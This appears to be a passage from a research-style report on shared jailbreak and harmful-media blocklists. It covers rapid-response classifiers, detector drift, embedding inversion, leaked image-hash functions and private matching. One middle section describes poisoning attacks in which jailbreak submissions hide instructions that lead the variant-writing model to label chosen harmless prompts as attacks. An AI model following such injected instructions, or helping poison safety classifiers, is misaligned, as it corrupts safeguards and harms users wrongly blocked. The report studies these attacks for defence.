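Their benchmark covers six types of attack on three chatbots, including GPT-4o. It measures how often a defence stops new attacks of the same kind as the examples, and how often it stops altered versions that the examples didn't include, such as a request in a different code. It also measures how many harmless prompts the system refuses, using WildChat, a public collection of people's real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers compared five defences, all of which used the generated variants:

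| Defence | What it does with known jailbreaks | Attacks like the examples | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Trains a language model to recognise them | Success rate falls by a factor of more than 240 | Falls by a factor of more than 15 |
| Text patterns | Writes a search pattern for each one and blocks any prompt that fits | Falls by a factor of more than 15 | Falls, but this defence loses much of its effect |
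| Embedding classifier | Learns to separate their embeddings from those of harmless prompts | Falls | Falls, but this defence loses much of its effect |
| Retrieval | Shows a classifier the five most similar known jailbreaks | Falls | Holds up better than patterns or embeddings |
| Protective text | Adds a reminder to the user's prompt | Falls | Sometimes works better than on attacks like the examples |

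The factors in the table are for a single observed example of each type of attack.

The text patterns are the closest to a shared list. Each pattern comes from one known jailbreak or variant, and a single match blocks a prompt. They worked very well on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones, which is also the main weakness of the prompt lists described earlier. The retrieval defence is a compromise, since it searches a list by meaning but leaves the decision to a model. Its better results on altered attacks suggest that a list can be useful even if a match doesn't block a prompt by itself.

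All five defences refused more harmless prompts than the original system did, but the retrained classifier refused only slightly more. The researchers had set its threshold to keep refusals on the training data at their old level, so it didn't succeed simply by blocking more of everything. But they note that the original classifier had probably never seen WildChat. Some of the improvement may have come from learning what ordinary WildChat prompts look like, and a company whose users write differently might see more false positives.

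The altered attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody studied the retrained classifier and then tried to get past it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know about the method may design attacks against it. They also say that a quick response may not be enough when a single answer can cause great harm, because the company acts only after a jailbreak has worked. This limits the method most for weapons, where companies most want protection, while the method helps more if an attacker needs the model's help for weeks.

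### From the laboratory to Anthropic and Sangfor

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers its protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes a test of the method on attacks by people who had tried to break one of the company's earlier classifiers. Anthropic sorted about 16,000 prompts by date and trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half. The report says the share of successful attacks in the later half fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. This test is more realistic than the benchmark because real people developed the later attacks over time, but they were attacking the old classifier, not the new one.

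Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one to two hours, although deploying a new classifier could take days. The false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent with the new classifier. Anthropic expected that adding harmless biology questions to the training data would probably fix this.

In its report, the company says it can use generated variants when a new jailbreak appears. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that Anthropic's safeguards use Rapid Response in production.

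In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company trained an improved classifier in response to this report. The classifier is said to block the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also to flag harmless coding requests more often. It is unclear from the announcement whether the training used generated variants. A flagged request goes to a less capable model instead of being refused, so a false positive disrupts the user less than a refusal would.

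Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, has automated more of the process. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has been Sangfor's main way of updating its safety classifier since April 2026. Staff first confirm that a threat is new and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and software checks the labels before training begins. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the previous manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

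### How quickly does a detector go out of date?

A classifier that nobody retrains gets worse as people invent new jailbreaks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent.

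Weekly retraining prevented nearly all of this decline. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the unchanged detector caught 95.8 per cent of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one 99.7 per cent. Retraining worked equally well when the detector labelled each week's new prompts itself and the researchers trained the next version on those labels without anyone checking them. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise each week's new ones.

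But a detector that trains on its own labels needs enough hand-labelled data at the start. When the researchers labelled only the first week by hand instead of the first month, it caught 97.3 per cent at a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent. With correct labels every week, it caught 99.8 per cent.

The test was easier than it appears, because about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks reused 76 texts from a public website, combined with different harmful requests. A list that compared wording might have caught many of them too, but someone would have had to add each new text as it appeared, which retraining made unnecessary.

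The retrained detector missed most jailbreaks of kinds that weren't in its training data. When Piet and colleagues tested it on two machine-made kinds, GCG and AutoDAN, it caught 12 per cent of the GCG prompts and 9 per cent of the AutoDAN prompts. A classifier that labels its own training data will usually mark such unfamiliar attacks as harmless, and training on those labels reinforces the mistake.

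The researchers therefore built a second system that tests what a prompt does. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request in it with others and checks whether a model answers those too. A prompt that works for many requests is probably a jailbreak. The system caught 79 per cent of the GCG prompts and 51 per cent of the AutoDAN prompts that had produced a harmful answer. On the main collection it caught 95.9 per cent of successful jailbreaks, but with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. That error rate is too high for blocking prompts automatically, so the researchers suggest using the system to find new attacks for analysts to examine. A shared database could use the same test to check whether a submitted jailbreak works.

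Other studies also find that fixed classifiers perform poorly against unfamiliar attacks. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama Guard on 100 plainly worded harmful requests, and it caught 72 per cent. When they disguised the same requests in three ways, it caught 50, 20 and 12 per cent. Their own detector identifies prompts unlike its training data and is then updated on them. It typically needed two training updates to reach its best result against a new attack, though some attacks took as many as 38. Its F1 score on familiar prompts stayed at about 85 per cent, so the updates did little damage to its earlier performance. *DARWIN* (2026) reports that a classifier trained continuously against an evolving attacker caught an average of 95.0 per cent of unsafe prompts across nine tests, more than any other classifier in the comparison.

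Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. That assumption matters more for a detector that keeps learning than for a fixed one, because the learning detector trains on the prompts users send.

### What 18 bad submissions can do

Huang and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on Rapid Response. Their simulated attacker could submit jailbreaks but could not change the harmless training prompts or any labels. Each submission had to remain a real jailbreak, because another model checked that it was still harmful. An outsider could get this much access through a programme that invites people to report jailbreaks, such as the one Anthropic announced for Fable 5 in June 2026.

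The submissions also contained instructions aimed at the model that writes the variants. When that model followed them, it produced harmless text of the attacker's choice, which entered the training data labelled as a jailbreak.

The classifier was Meta's Llama Guard 4, trained on 3,000 generated attacks and 3,000 harmless queries from WildChat. Each submission led to about three generated attacks, so 18 poisoned submissions accounted for 1 per cent of the training data. Those 18 were about 2 per cent of the roughly 900 jailbreaks used to generate the attacks.

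| What the attacker wanted the classifier to flag | Harmless prompts flagged in the target group | Harmless prompts flagged outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0–23%, depending on the format |
| Text in JSON, a format for structured data | 100% | 0–8%, depending on the format |
| Questions in plain text | 90.5% | 0–2%, depending on the format |
| Questions on professional law | 98% | 4.7% on average in attacks on five subjects |
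| Questions that mention ChatGPT | 98% | 19% of questions that mention Claude |

A classifier trained without the poisoned submissions flagged almost none of the questions in the format and subject tests. The poisoned submissions made the classifier flag 96 per cent of econometrics questions but only 47 per cent of high-school biology questions. The attack also affected questions that the attacker hadn't supplied. The attacks on text formats used questions from one collection of exam questions and were nearly as effective on another.

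A company might not notice this kind of damage. If one harmless prompt in 200 is about professional law, flagging 98 per cent of those prompts raises the overall false positive rate by only about half a percentage point. Companies also expect a few more false positives after retraining, as Anthropic found with its biology questions, so a small rise wouldn't look suspicious. An attacker who wanted to hurt a competitor could target prompts that mention the competitor's name and leave nearly everyone else unaffected.

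Attacks on all users are harder to hide. When 5 per cent of the training data was poisoned, the classifier flagged 39 to 50 per cent of ordinary user questions in four collections, compared with 0.8 to 3.2 per cent without poisoning. A company would see this in even basic testing before release.

Huang and colleagues also showed that an attacker with the same access can teach the classifier to miss attacks.

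Ordinary testing may not reveal a narrow failure of either kind. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes similar experiments with classifiers that sort security alerts. A poisoned classifier could look like a major improvement over the original model while failing completely on the alerts the attacker had chosen. Most of the training data was good, so the improvement was real, which made the failure harder to suspect.

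The experiments used Meta's classifier and Google's Gemini models, so they don't show that Anthropic's classifiers have been poisoned, or how easily they could be. A company may also have checks that the researchers didn't reproduce. Before publishing, the researchers informed the organisations they thought might be affected.

They also warn that one malicious submission can turn into hundreds of training examples. In their own experiments it turned into about three, but Peng and colleagues generated up to 1,000 variants from a single observed jailbreak. The warning is therefore reasonable for a company that has seen only one example of a new attack. At that point the company is also in the greatest hurry and has the least to compare the submission with.

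### Two defences against poisoned submissions

The simplest defence is to have another language model inspect each submission before anyone uses it. In tests by Huang and colleagues, such a model missed 10.3 per cent of poisoned submissions and rejected 3.8 per cent of clean ones. It missed up to 24.1 per cent on some versions of the attack.

At the average rate, an attacker would have to send about 175 poisoned submissions to get 18 past the screen. That is a real obstacle if someone reviews the rejected submissions, because more than 150 of them should attract attention, but much less of one if the system discards them silently and lets the sender keep trying.

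Rejecting 3.8 per cent of clean submissions seems to do little harm when there are hundreds of examples of an attack, but it matters more if the rejected submission is the only known example. Screening is difficult partly because clean jailbreaks also contain strange and manipulative instructions, so they can look much like poisoned ones.

Huang and colleagues also tried to remove the malicious instructions and keep the rest. Among the poisoned submissions that the screen had caught, this deleted everything in 35 per cent and left traces of the attack in 56 per cent. An operator would therefore do better to set a suspicious submission aside for a person to examine than to use an automatically cleaned version.

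The other defence replaces the model that writes the variants with Meta SecAlign, which is trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it works on. This reduced false positives on professional law from 98 per cent to zero.

That result covers only one subject and attacks that didn't change in response to the defence. Huang and colleagues note that other researchers have broken SecAlign with attacks that adapt to it, and they expect the same to happen here. The defence is still useful because it stopped an attack that otherwise succeeded almost completely, and a company could combine it with screening.

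Neither defence checks the generated variants, where the damage should be easiest to see. A question about contract law labelled "jailbreak" is plainly mislabelled, even if the submission it came from looked normal. Sangfor's system does check each generated example, using instructions written for the particular threat, and sends back those with the wrong label. Ming and colleagues designed this check to catch mistakes by the models that write the examples, not to stop an attacker. It might also stop an attacker, but the checking model reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so it could be misled too.

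### Must a fast detector be easy to poison?

Huang and colleagues argue that a rapid-response system can't combine quick adaptation to new attacks, good generalisation, and resistance to manipulated training data. Their experiments show that one design with the first two properties lacked the third, but not that every design must. Their test of SecAlign is evidence against a strict conflict, because SecAlign removed the false positives on law without adding a slow manual step.

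A company might have to accept worse variants in exchange, since the researchers expect a specialised model to write them less well than the most advanced models do. The loss may be small, because Peng and colleagues got their main results with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and SecAlign is one too. But they also found that retraining the classifier on variants from the strongest model led to about 40 per cent fewer successful attacks than using variants from the weakest, though the improvement wasn't steady from one model to the next.

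The need for speed doesn't seem to rule out checking submissions either. Anthropic could train a classifier in less than an hour but sometimes needed days to deploy it, which leaves time to check the submissions. Sangfor has people confirm every new threat and still finishes within about a day. The conflict becomes serious if a company wants to respond within minutes or receives more submissions than people can check.

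A classifier's ability to generalise also makes it vulnerable to poisoning. It is useful because, after training on a few examples of an attack, it can detect versions that were not in its training data. But if it is trained on a few dozen harmless legal questions labelled as jailbreaks, it can also learn to treat legal questions in general as dangerous.

More harmless examples could help. When Sangfor's system learns about a new harmful subject, such as help with gambling, the harmless half of the training data is all about that subject too, so the classifier has to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Likewise, a large set of harmless legal questions would probably have weakened the attack on professional law. But a company would have to guess which subjects, formats and names an attacker might choose, and it can't cover them all.

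### A bad list entry and a bad training example

A bad list entry affects only prompts similar enough to match it, though if the list compares embeddings, these may include harmless prompts on the same topic. Huang and colleagues' attack made a classifier block nearly every question in a chosen subject or format, including questions that otherwise didn't resemble the planted examples. A deliberate attack can therefore affect a wider range of prompts through a classifier than through most lists.

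A classifier can often tolerate honest mistakes better than a list can. A mistaken list entry has its full effect however many good entries surround it, but a classifier learns from all its examples together and can learn the right rule even when some are wrong. Peng and colleagues say that the model they used to write variants of attacks often failed to produce faithful ones. Given an attack that asked for a bomb, it once wrote a request for a device to warn a community about emergencies. Their classifier worked well despite such errors. Scattered mistakes may partly cancel out, while an attacker makes sure that all the bad examples push the classifier toward the same error.

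A bad list entry is easy to remove once someone has found it. The system can record which entry caused each match, so one blocked user's complaint can lead to that entry. Deleting it stops the false matches as soon as members update their copies, and the other entries keep working.

A classifier doesn't show which training examples led it to block a prompt. It produces a score or a verdict, and although Sangfor's also produces a justification, that doesn't identify the examples either. To correct wrong blocks, someone would first have to notice that they have something in common, then search the training data for examples that could have caused them, trace those examples to the submissions they came from and remove every variant of those submissions. This is feasible only if the company has recorded which submission produced which example.

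Retraining afterwards is comparatively quick, taking a few hours by Anthropic's figures. But deleting the examples may not be enough if each new version starts from the previous one, as Sangfor's does, because the old version has already learned from them. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which hidden faults survived retraining. It is safer to go back to a version from before the poisoning and retrain it on clean data. Until that is done, the company must either keep the faulty classifier running or lose protection against every attack it has learned about since the earlier version.

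Correcting a classifier that blocks too much can take several weeks, as it did in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it released Fable 5. It then rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, created new training data and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Removing a known set of poisoned examples should take less time than redesigning a broad policy like this. But a company that knew only that its classifier was blocking too many biology questions might have to do much of the same work.

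How far the damage spreads also depends on what the companies share. If they share a list and use the same threshold, a bad entry has the same effect at every member. If they share jailbreaks and train separately, a poisoned submission reaches every member but may work on only some of them, because one company's writing model may follow the malicious instructions when another's doesn't. If they share the trained classifier, every member gets all of its faults, and none has a differently trained classifier to compare it with.

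A company can also use both. It can add the text of a new jailbreak to a list that blocks exact and nearly exact matches right away, because a mistake there would affect few people and be easy to reverse. It can then take a day or more to check the submission and its variants before training a classifier on them. Anyone who rewords the jailbreak during that time may get past the list. For most jailbreaks, the delay would probably do less harm than training on a poisoned submission, but for one that gives detailed help with a weapon, a company might reasonably train first and check afterwards.

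## What do shared fingerprints reveal, and should they stay secret?

Members of a shared database need access to its fingerprints, but anyone with access may learn what is on the list or test altered items against it. A member that can only send queries to the operator can still run these tests, but more slowly. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a phishing gang that poses as an ordinary user to find out which of its fake websites are already on a blocklist.

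Secrecy makes this harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the list for entries that don't belong. The messaging app Signal publishes nearly all its code but keeps its spam filter secret, because its developers expect that spammers would read the filter's code and adapt.

Leaking a database of jailbreaks could do more harm than leaking a database of images. Someone trying to get a forbidden image past a filter already has the image, but someone who could read a list of jailbreaks would learn new attacks. The companies sharing the database would already be blocking those prompts, but other AI companies might not be.

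### How much of a picture comes back?

Microsoft says nobody can recreate an image from its PhotoDNA fingerprint. The computer scientist Anish Athalye tested this claim in *Inverting PhotoDNA* (2021), using a leaked copy of the software. He computed the fingerprints of large collections of pictures and trained a neural network to turn each fingerprint back into a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels. The best results looked like poor thumbnails, showing the rough shapes of bodies and faces.

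Most of the detail in these thumbnails can't have come from the fingerprint. A colour picture of that size has 30,000 numbers and the fingerprint has only 144, so the network fills in the rest from what it learned in training. PhotoDNA discards colour, so the network has to guess that too. A network trained only on celebrity portraits tended to draw faces even when the original picture had none.

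Athalye chose his main examples by hand, partly for their quality, and added five random ones to show typical results. Twenning and colleagues call even the good examples very blurry and doubt that anyone could use the method to identify a person or recover a detailed picture. The inversion tests by Madden and colleagues support the same conclusion. But Deryck and colleagues recovered rough shapes in 2026 using their mathematical description of the function. This is better evidence that the fingerprint contains the shapes than a trained network's output would be, since such a network can draw a plausible figure that was never in the picture.

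Microsoft's claim is therefore too strong, but a leaked list of PhotoDNA fingerprints would not amount to a collection of abuse images. It is less clear whether PhotoDNA meets one of the requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008. According to *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, the technology was not supposed to "extract or share any identifiable image content". A blurred outline will rarely identify anyone, but a person who already has a photograph can compute its fingerprint and check whether it is on the list.

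The same applies to the fingerprints of users' own pictures, which a company might store or send to an operator. Twenning and colleagues recommend that these never leave a user's device unless they match. NeuralHash's fingerprints are only 96 bits long, yet earlier researchers could use them to guess what kind of picture each came from, succeeding up to 52 per cent of the time for some categories. A longer fingerprint could reduce accidental collisions, but it would also reveal more about the picture.

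### From an embedding back to a prompt

Embeddings reveal much more than image fingerprints do. The first attacks on them recovered only a loose collection of words, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). In 2023 Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, a method that in its best test exactly recovered 92 per cent of texts 32 tokens long, or roughly two dozen words.

Vec2text reconstructs a text from its embedding by repeated guessing. One model makes a first guess. The attacker then computes the embedding of the guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to improve the wording. This repeats until the embeddings stop getting closer. The attacker needs the stolen embedding, the name of the embedding model and a way to run that model on their own texts. If the model is commercial, anyone can run it by paying for access.

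In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried the method on two newer commercial models and an older open one. They used 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed up to five rounds of correction.

| Embedding model | Numbers in each embedding | Health-related instructions recovered exactly | General instructions recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
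| GTR-base (open) | 768 | 14.8% | 11.1% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 1,024 | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 47.4% | 24.5% |

A recovered text counted as exact if it differed from the original only in capital letters or surrounding spaces. Longer embeddings revealed more, but three models are too few to show that length was the reason. The health questions may have been easier to recover because many begin the same way, for example by asking about the symptoms of a disease. These rates are much lower than the 92 per cent from 2023, but the two studies used different texts and settings, so the drop doesn't show that newer embeddings are safer.

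The attack takes little computing power. Training the two models for OpenAI's embeddings took about two and a half days on five graphics cards. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two newer methods that need even less preparation. One works from a small number of leaked embeddings, and the other, Zero2Text, needs no training and no leaked examples. But every attack the paper compares requires either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. With a shared database, it would be hard to keep attackers from getting access to the model, because every member must be able to run it.

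Someone who stole embeddings of dangerous prompts could therefore probably read many of the short prompts. Plain requests for forbidden information are often short enough to recover, but they would teach an attacker little, because such requests are rarely secret. Jailbreaks would be more useful to steal but harder to recover. Those that Shen and colleagues collected were, on average, more than four times as long as the longest passages (128 tokens) on which Elaasar and Lopes trained their models. An attacker would more likely get the general idea of a long jailbreak than its wording, but that might be enough, since a person or a language model could write new versions and try them on a chatbot.

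A leak could also expose innocent people. If a company fingerprints every prompt its defences flag, some entries will be harmless prompts that contain private information. The Microsoft design by Gill and colleagues reduces this risk because it removes personal details first, and its shortened fingerprints should give an attacker much less information.

Another defence is to add noise to embeddings before sharing them. *TextCrafter* (2025) describes the conflict between making the attacker's reconstruction worse and keeping the embedding close enough to the original to remain useful. Suppose the noise moves each entry in a matching list by at most ε, and a prompt matches if its distance d from an entry is at most t. Its distance from the noisy entry can then be between d − ε and d + ε. To keep every earlier match, the operator must raise the threshold to t + ε, and prompts as far as t + 2ε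 from the original entry may then match too. Adding more noise for privacy therefore leads to more false matches, or to more missed jailbreaks if the operator leaves the threshold unchanged.

A list of cryptographic hashes doesn't have this problem, because nobody can recover a long text from its hash. But anyone who holds the list can check whether a guessed prompt is on it, so short or well-known prompts get little protection.

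### Two secret functions that got out

Operators can also try to keep the fingerprint function secret so that attackers can't compute fingerprints. Microsoft did this with PhotoDNA, which companies could use only under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The secret lasted about 12 years, from 2009 until the leak in 2021. The leaked files were compiled software, which could compute fingerprints but didn't show how. Deryck and colleagues worked out the mathematics by March 2026. They released no code, but a developer who goes by ArcaneNibble then reconstructed the whole algorithm from the leaked files and published it with explanatory comments.

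NeuralHash stayed secret for only about two weeks after Apple announced its scanning plan. Schneier (2021) noted in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* that the software was already on people's phones in iOS 14.3. Someone using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found it there and built a working copy, which made the first forged collision possible. According to AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3*, Apple said the extracted version was out of date and wouldn't be used. But updating the software couldn't keep it secret for long, since Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone running iOS 16.2.

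People disagreed about how much the extraction mattered. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argued that the collision was unsurprising and didn't change much. Schneier thought it showed that Apple had examined the cryptography but not how attackers would approach the whole system. Apple's secret second hash partly addressed that concern. A hash that never leaves a company's servers is easier to protect than one on every phone, as PhotoDNA's 12 years of secrecy suggest, but the company can't make it secret again after a leak.

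Cryptographers usually publish the function and keep only a key secret, because a key is easy to replace. PhotoDNA and NeuralHash have no key, so if the function leaked, a company would have to replace all of it and recompute its lists. A secret salt works somewhat like a key, but every member of a shared database would have to hold it.

For prompts, the fingerprinting function may not be secret, since many embedding models are free to download and companies sell access to others. An operator could train a private model, but it would then have to either distribute the model to all the members or compute every fingerprint itself, which would mean seeing the members' prompts.

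### What outsiders found

The main argument for openness is that independent testers found faults that the companies hadn't reported. Some faults in PhotoDNA are basic. Deryck and colleagues found that it uses only the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, so pictures with very different colours can have identical fingerprints. Pictures whose fingerprint is all zeros are also trivially easy to find. If one got onto a list, every other such picture would match it. An operator can easily reject such an entry, but only if it knows about the problem.

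*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* found no independent, rigorous test of either company's accuracy claims, even though hundreds of companies use PhotoDNA. It calls for companies to publish their hash designs and testing methods. Publishing the testing methods may be more useful. Outsiders could have settled much of the confusion about the "one in 50 billion" figure if they had known which pictures, list and threshold it referred to, and that information would not have helped anyone evade PhotoDNA.

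By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists had signed an open letter, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), which argues that all widely deployed perceptual hashes are "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed". The letter opposes a European proposal to scan private messages, so it is political as well as technical. It adds no separate evidence about PhotoDNA, because it relies on recent research, and the people behind it include Preneel and Leblanc-Albarel, who wrote both of the recent papers on PhotoDNA's weaknesses. It does show that many specialists now accept their findings.

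Publishing a function doesn't make it hard to attack. Meta published PDQ in 2019, and researchers have evaded it and forged matches for it, just as they have with PhotoDNA. But PDQ's users could learn about its weaknesses early and plan for them. Secrecy may have kept some people from attacking PhotoDNA during its first 12 years, though nobody can measure how many. Still, an operator choosing a function today should assume that attackers will eventually get a copy, so it makes more sense to publish the function and let people test it than to rely on secrecy.

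Publishing the fingerprints would let anyone test altered items against them on their own computer, as often as they liked, and for prompts it might also reveal the jailbreaks. Several cryptographic methods let companies match against a list without seeing it.

### Matching against a list that nobody can see

One simple method comes from people who exchange information about cyberattacks. CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's computer security incident response centre, presented a format for sharing lists of confidential search terms as Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits, all initially 0. To add a term, a program uses hash functions to choose a few positions and sets the bits there to 1. To look up a term, it computes the term's positions the same way and checks whether they all contain a 1.

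A Bloom filter never misses a listed term, but it sometimes matches an unlisted one because other terms have filled all its positions. With ten bits and seven positions per listed term, about 0.8 per cent of unlisted terms match, and a longer filter lowers that rate. Anyone who holds the filter can't read the terms in it, but can test as many guesses as they like. The filter finds only exact copies.

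Private matching prevents unlimited guessing by requiring the operator's help with every lookup. Cryptographers call the general problem private set intersection. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains that two parties who each hold a set can find the items they have in common without revealing anything else about either set. Google's *Private Set Membership* outlines a version for checking a single item. In a common form of this method, the lookup goes as follows:

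1. The operator has a secret number b. It converts each listed item y into a number h(y), raises that number to the power b and stores the result.
2. A member who wants to check an item x picks a random secret number a and sends the operator h(x)^a.
3. The operator raises this to the power b and returns h(x)^(ab), along with its protected entries.
4. The member removes a, which leaves h(x)^b, and checks whether this equals any of the entries.

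The calculations use a kind of arithmetic that makes it infeasible to work out a or b from the results. The operator therefore doesn't learn what the member asked about, and the member can't test further guesses without asking the operator again.

Sending the whole list for every lookup would be slow, so Google sorts the entries into groups and needs only one group per query. The operator has to learn a small part of the item's hash to choose the group. Thomas and colleagues think even this reveals too much for encrypted messages. AI companies might accept it, because they already read their users' prompts and would mainly want to hide them from the operator and each other.

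Private matching is easiest when it only has to find identical items. Image hashes and embeddings need near matches, which are harder to compute in secret. Kulshrestha and Mayer, in *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, developed a method for perceptual hashes in which a device computes the distance between two fingerprints while they are encrypted. Thomas and colleagues chose cryptographic hashes instead because attackers can't practically forge matches for them. This protects innocent users well, but cryptographic hashes can't detect near matches.

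Neither method stops a member from testing altered prompts one at a time. The operator can limit how many queries each member sends, but it can't see what they contain, so a member testing versions of one jailbreak would look much like a member checking ordinary prompts.

Apple's 2021 plan was the best-known design for private matching. Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk (2026) note in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context* that critics mostly accepted the plan's security proofs but objected that it placed too much trust in Apple's staff and gave users no way to detect abuse. A proof that a system reveals only the matches can't establish that the right things are on the list it checks against.

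Canetti and colleagues also found a leak that nobody seems to have discussed publicly in five years of debate. If Apple encrypted stored photos so that identical files stayed identical after encryption, it could learn who had pictures on the list, even if they had fewer than the number needed for a report. The leak came from combining the matching system with this kind of storage, which the proofs for the matching system alone didn't cover.

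### Proving facts about a secret list

Other cryptographic schemes let outsiders check certain facts about a list without seeing it. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed three such checks in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*. Thomas and colleagues at Google designed a system in which the organisations that supply entries sign them and users can verify that everyone is checked against the same list.

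| Check | What people can verify | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Outside approval | Named groups have approved the list | The groups may be mistaken or under pressure |
| Proof of absence | A particular lawful item is not on the list | Lawful items that nobody thought to ask about |
| Notice of false matches | A user eventually learns of a false match | The match may already have done harm |
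| Signed entries | Which organisation supplied an entry | A signed entry can still be wrong |
| Proof of inclusion | An entry is on the same list that everyone else uses | The whole list may be wrong in the same way |

The proof of inclusion uses a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value remains, which it publishes. Changing any entry would change that value, so the operator can't secretly add an entry for one person's device without changing the final value for that person's list. To prove that an entry is on the list, the operator reveals only one hash from each level of the tree, about 20 for a list of a million entries.

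This would stop a government from quietly targeting one user, but not from adding a political image to everyone's list. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge they can't prevent suppliers from adding harmless items. They assume suppliers want to avoid being caught, so their design lets users take proof of a wrongful match to anyone they trust, such as a journalist or a judge. It also gives auditors special access to the list and the original items.

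Proof of absence comes closest to exposing a poisoned entry. If an attacker had altered a genuine entry to have the same fingerprint as a well-known news photograph, the operator couldn't prove that the photograph's fingerprint was absent. This works only if someone thinks to ask about that photograph. It would be less useful for prompts, because people can phrase a harmless question in countless ways, and a system that matches by meaning would have to prove that no entry was close to the question.

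Scheffler and colleagues say that technology alone can't fully settle whether a list deserves trust, and that somebody still has to look at the original items. The law allows very few people to look at abuse images. A database of jailbreaks could more easily keep the full text of each prompt and show it to approved auditors. But operators would want to show the most dangerous prompts to as few people as possible, so a false entry among them could stay on the list for a long time.

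## How can operators check entries and limit the harm of a wrong match?

Operators can check an entry before they list it, let members dispute it later, and have a person review a match before anyone acts on it. These checks catch different errors, but each one takes time or leaves some harmful material unlisted. The published rules cover the early steps in the most detail, and cover much less of what should happen after someone finds a bad entry, when every member has to stop using it and undo the damage.

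### Before an entry goes on the list

Checking contributors takes little work because an operator can do it once per company instead of once per entry. When GIFCT took over running its database from Meta in 2022, it made every company sign a new agreement. GIFCT (2022) reported that five of the 14 companies with access lost it because they weren't members.

A vetted contributor can still make mistakes, and its trusted status may make them more harmful. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", such as the Central Bank of Ireland, which reports financial scams. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) warns that this priority is a risk if the flagger chooses its reports badly. It also suggests that databases automatically flag unusual behaviour, which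 might reveal a member's stolen login.

An operator can also have someone other than the contributor review each item. Internet Watch Foundation staff assess every image and video against the threshold for criminal material before they create a hash, according to *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. In 2025 they added about 870 items a day to the foundation's hash list this way. Tech Against Terrorism, which keeps its own database, considers verification crucial for terrorist material too, because context often determines whether the material breaks a rule.

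GIFCT decides once for each attack whether members can add footage of it to the database. Its board must formally agree, and the attacker or an accomplice must have made the footage. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), it opened the database to new attack footage only twice in 2025, for stabbings in Finland and Russia. The restriction on who made the footage keeps out bystanders' videos, which are often evidence or news, but it also means that members can't use the database to find harmful copies of those videos.

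Having a second person check everything GIFCT already lists would be a big but not impossible job. At a minute each, its 408,000 distinct items would take one person 6,800 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Checking all 2.4 million fingerprints separately would take about six times as long. But the contributors would have to supply the pictures, and GIFCT spent only $215,588 on the database and incident response together in 2025.

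Even a careful reviewer can't see whether a genuine terrorist image also matches harmless pictures, but a test against harmless material can reveal this. If none of n randomly chosen harmless items matches the entry, its false match rate p could still be as high as the value that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which is about 3/n. At any higher rate, a test with no matches would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. A clean test on a million pictures therefore can't rule out a rate of three per million, or 3,000 false matches a day at a site with a billion uploads.

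Random samples are also bad at finding narrow errors. Suppose an entry in a prompt database matches half the harmless questions on some subject, and one prompt in 100,000 is about that subject. A test on 100,000 random prompts would miss the error about 61 per cent of the time, while a test on 100 harmless questions about the subject would almost certainly find it. Operators should therefore also test each new entry on harmless items that resemble it. Such a test could be quick, but someone has to collect the items first.

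### Labels and feedback in GIFCT's database

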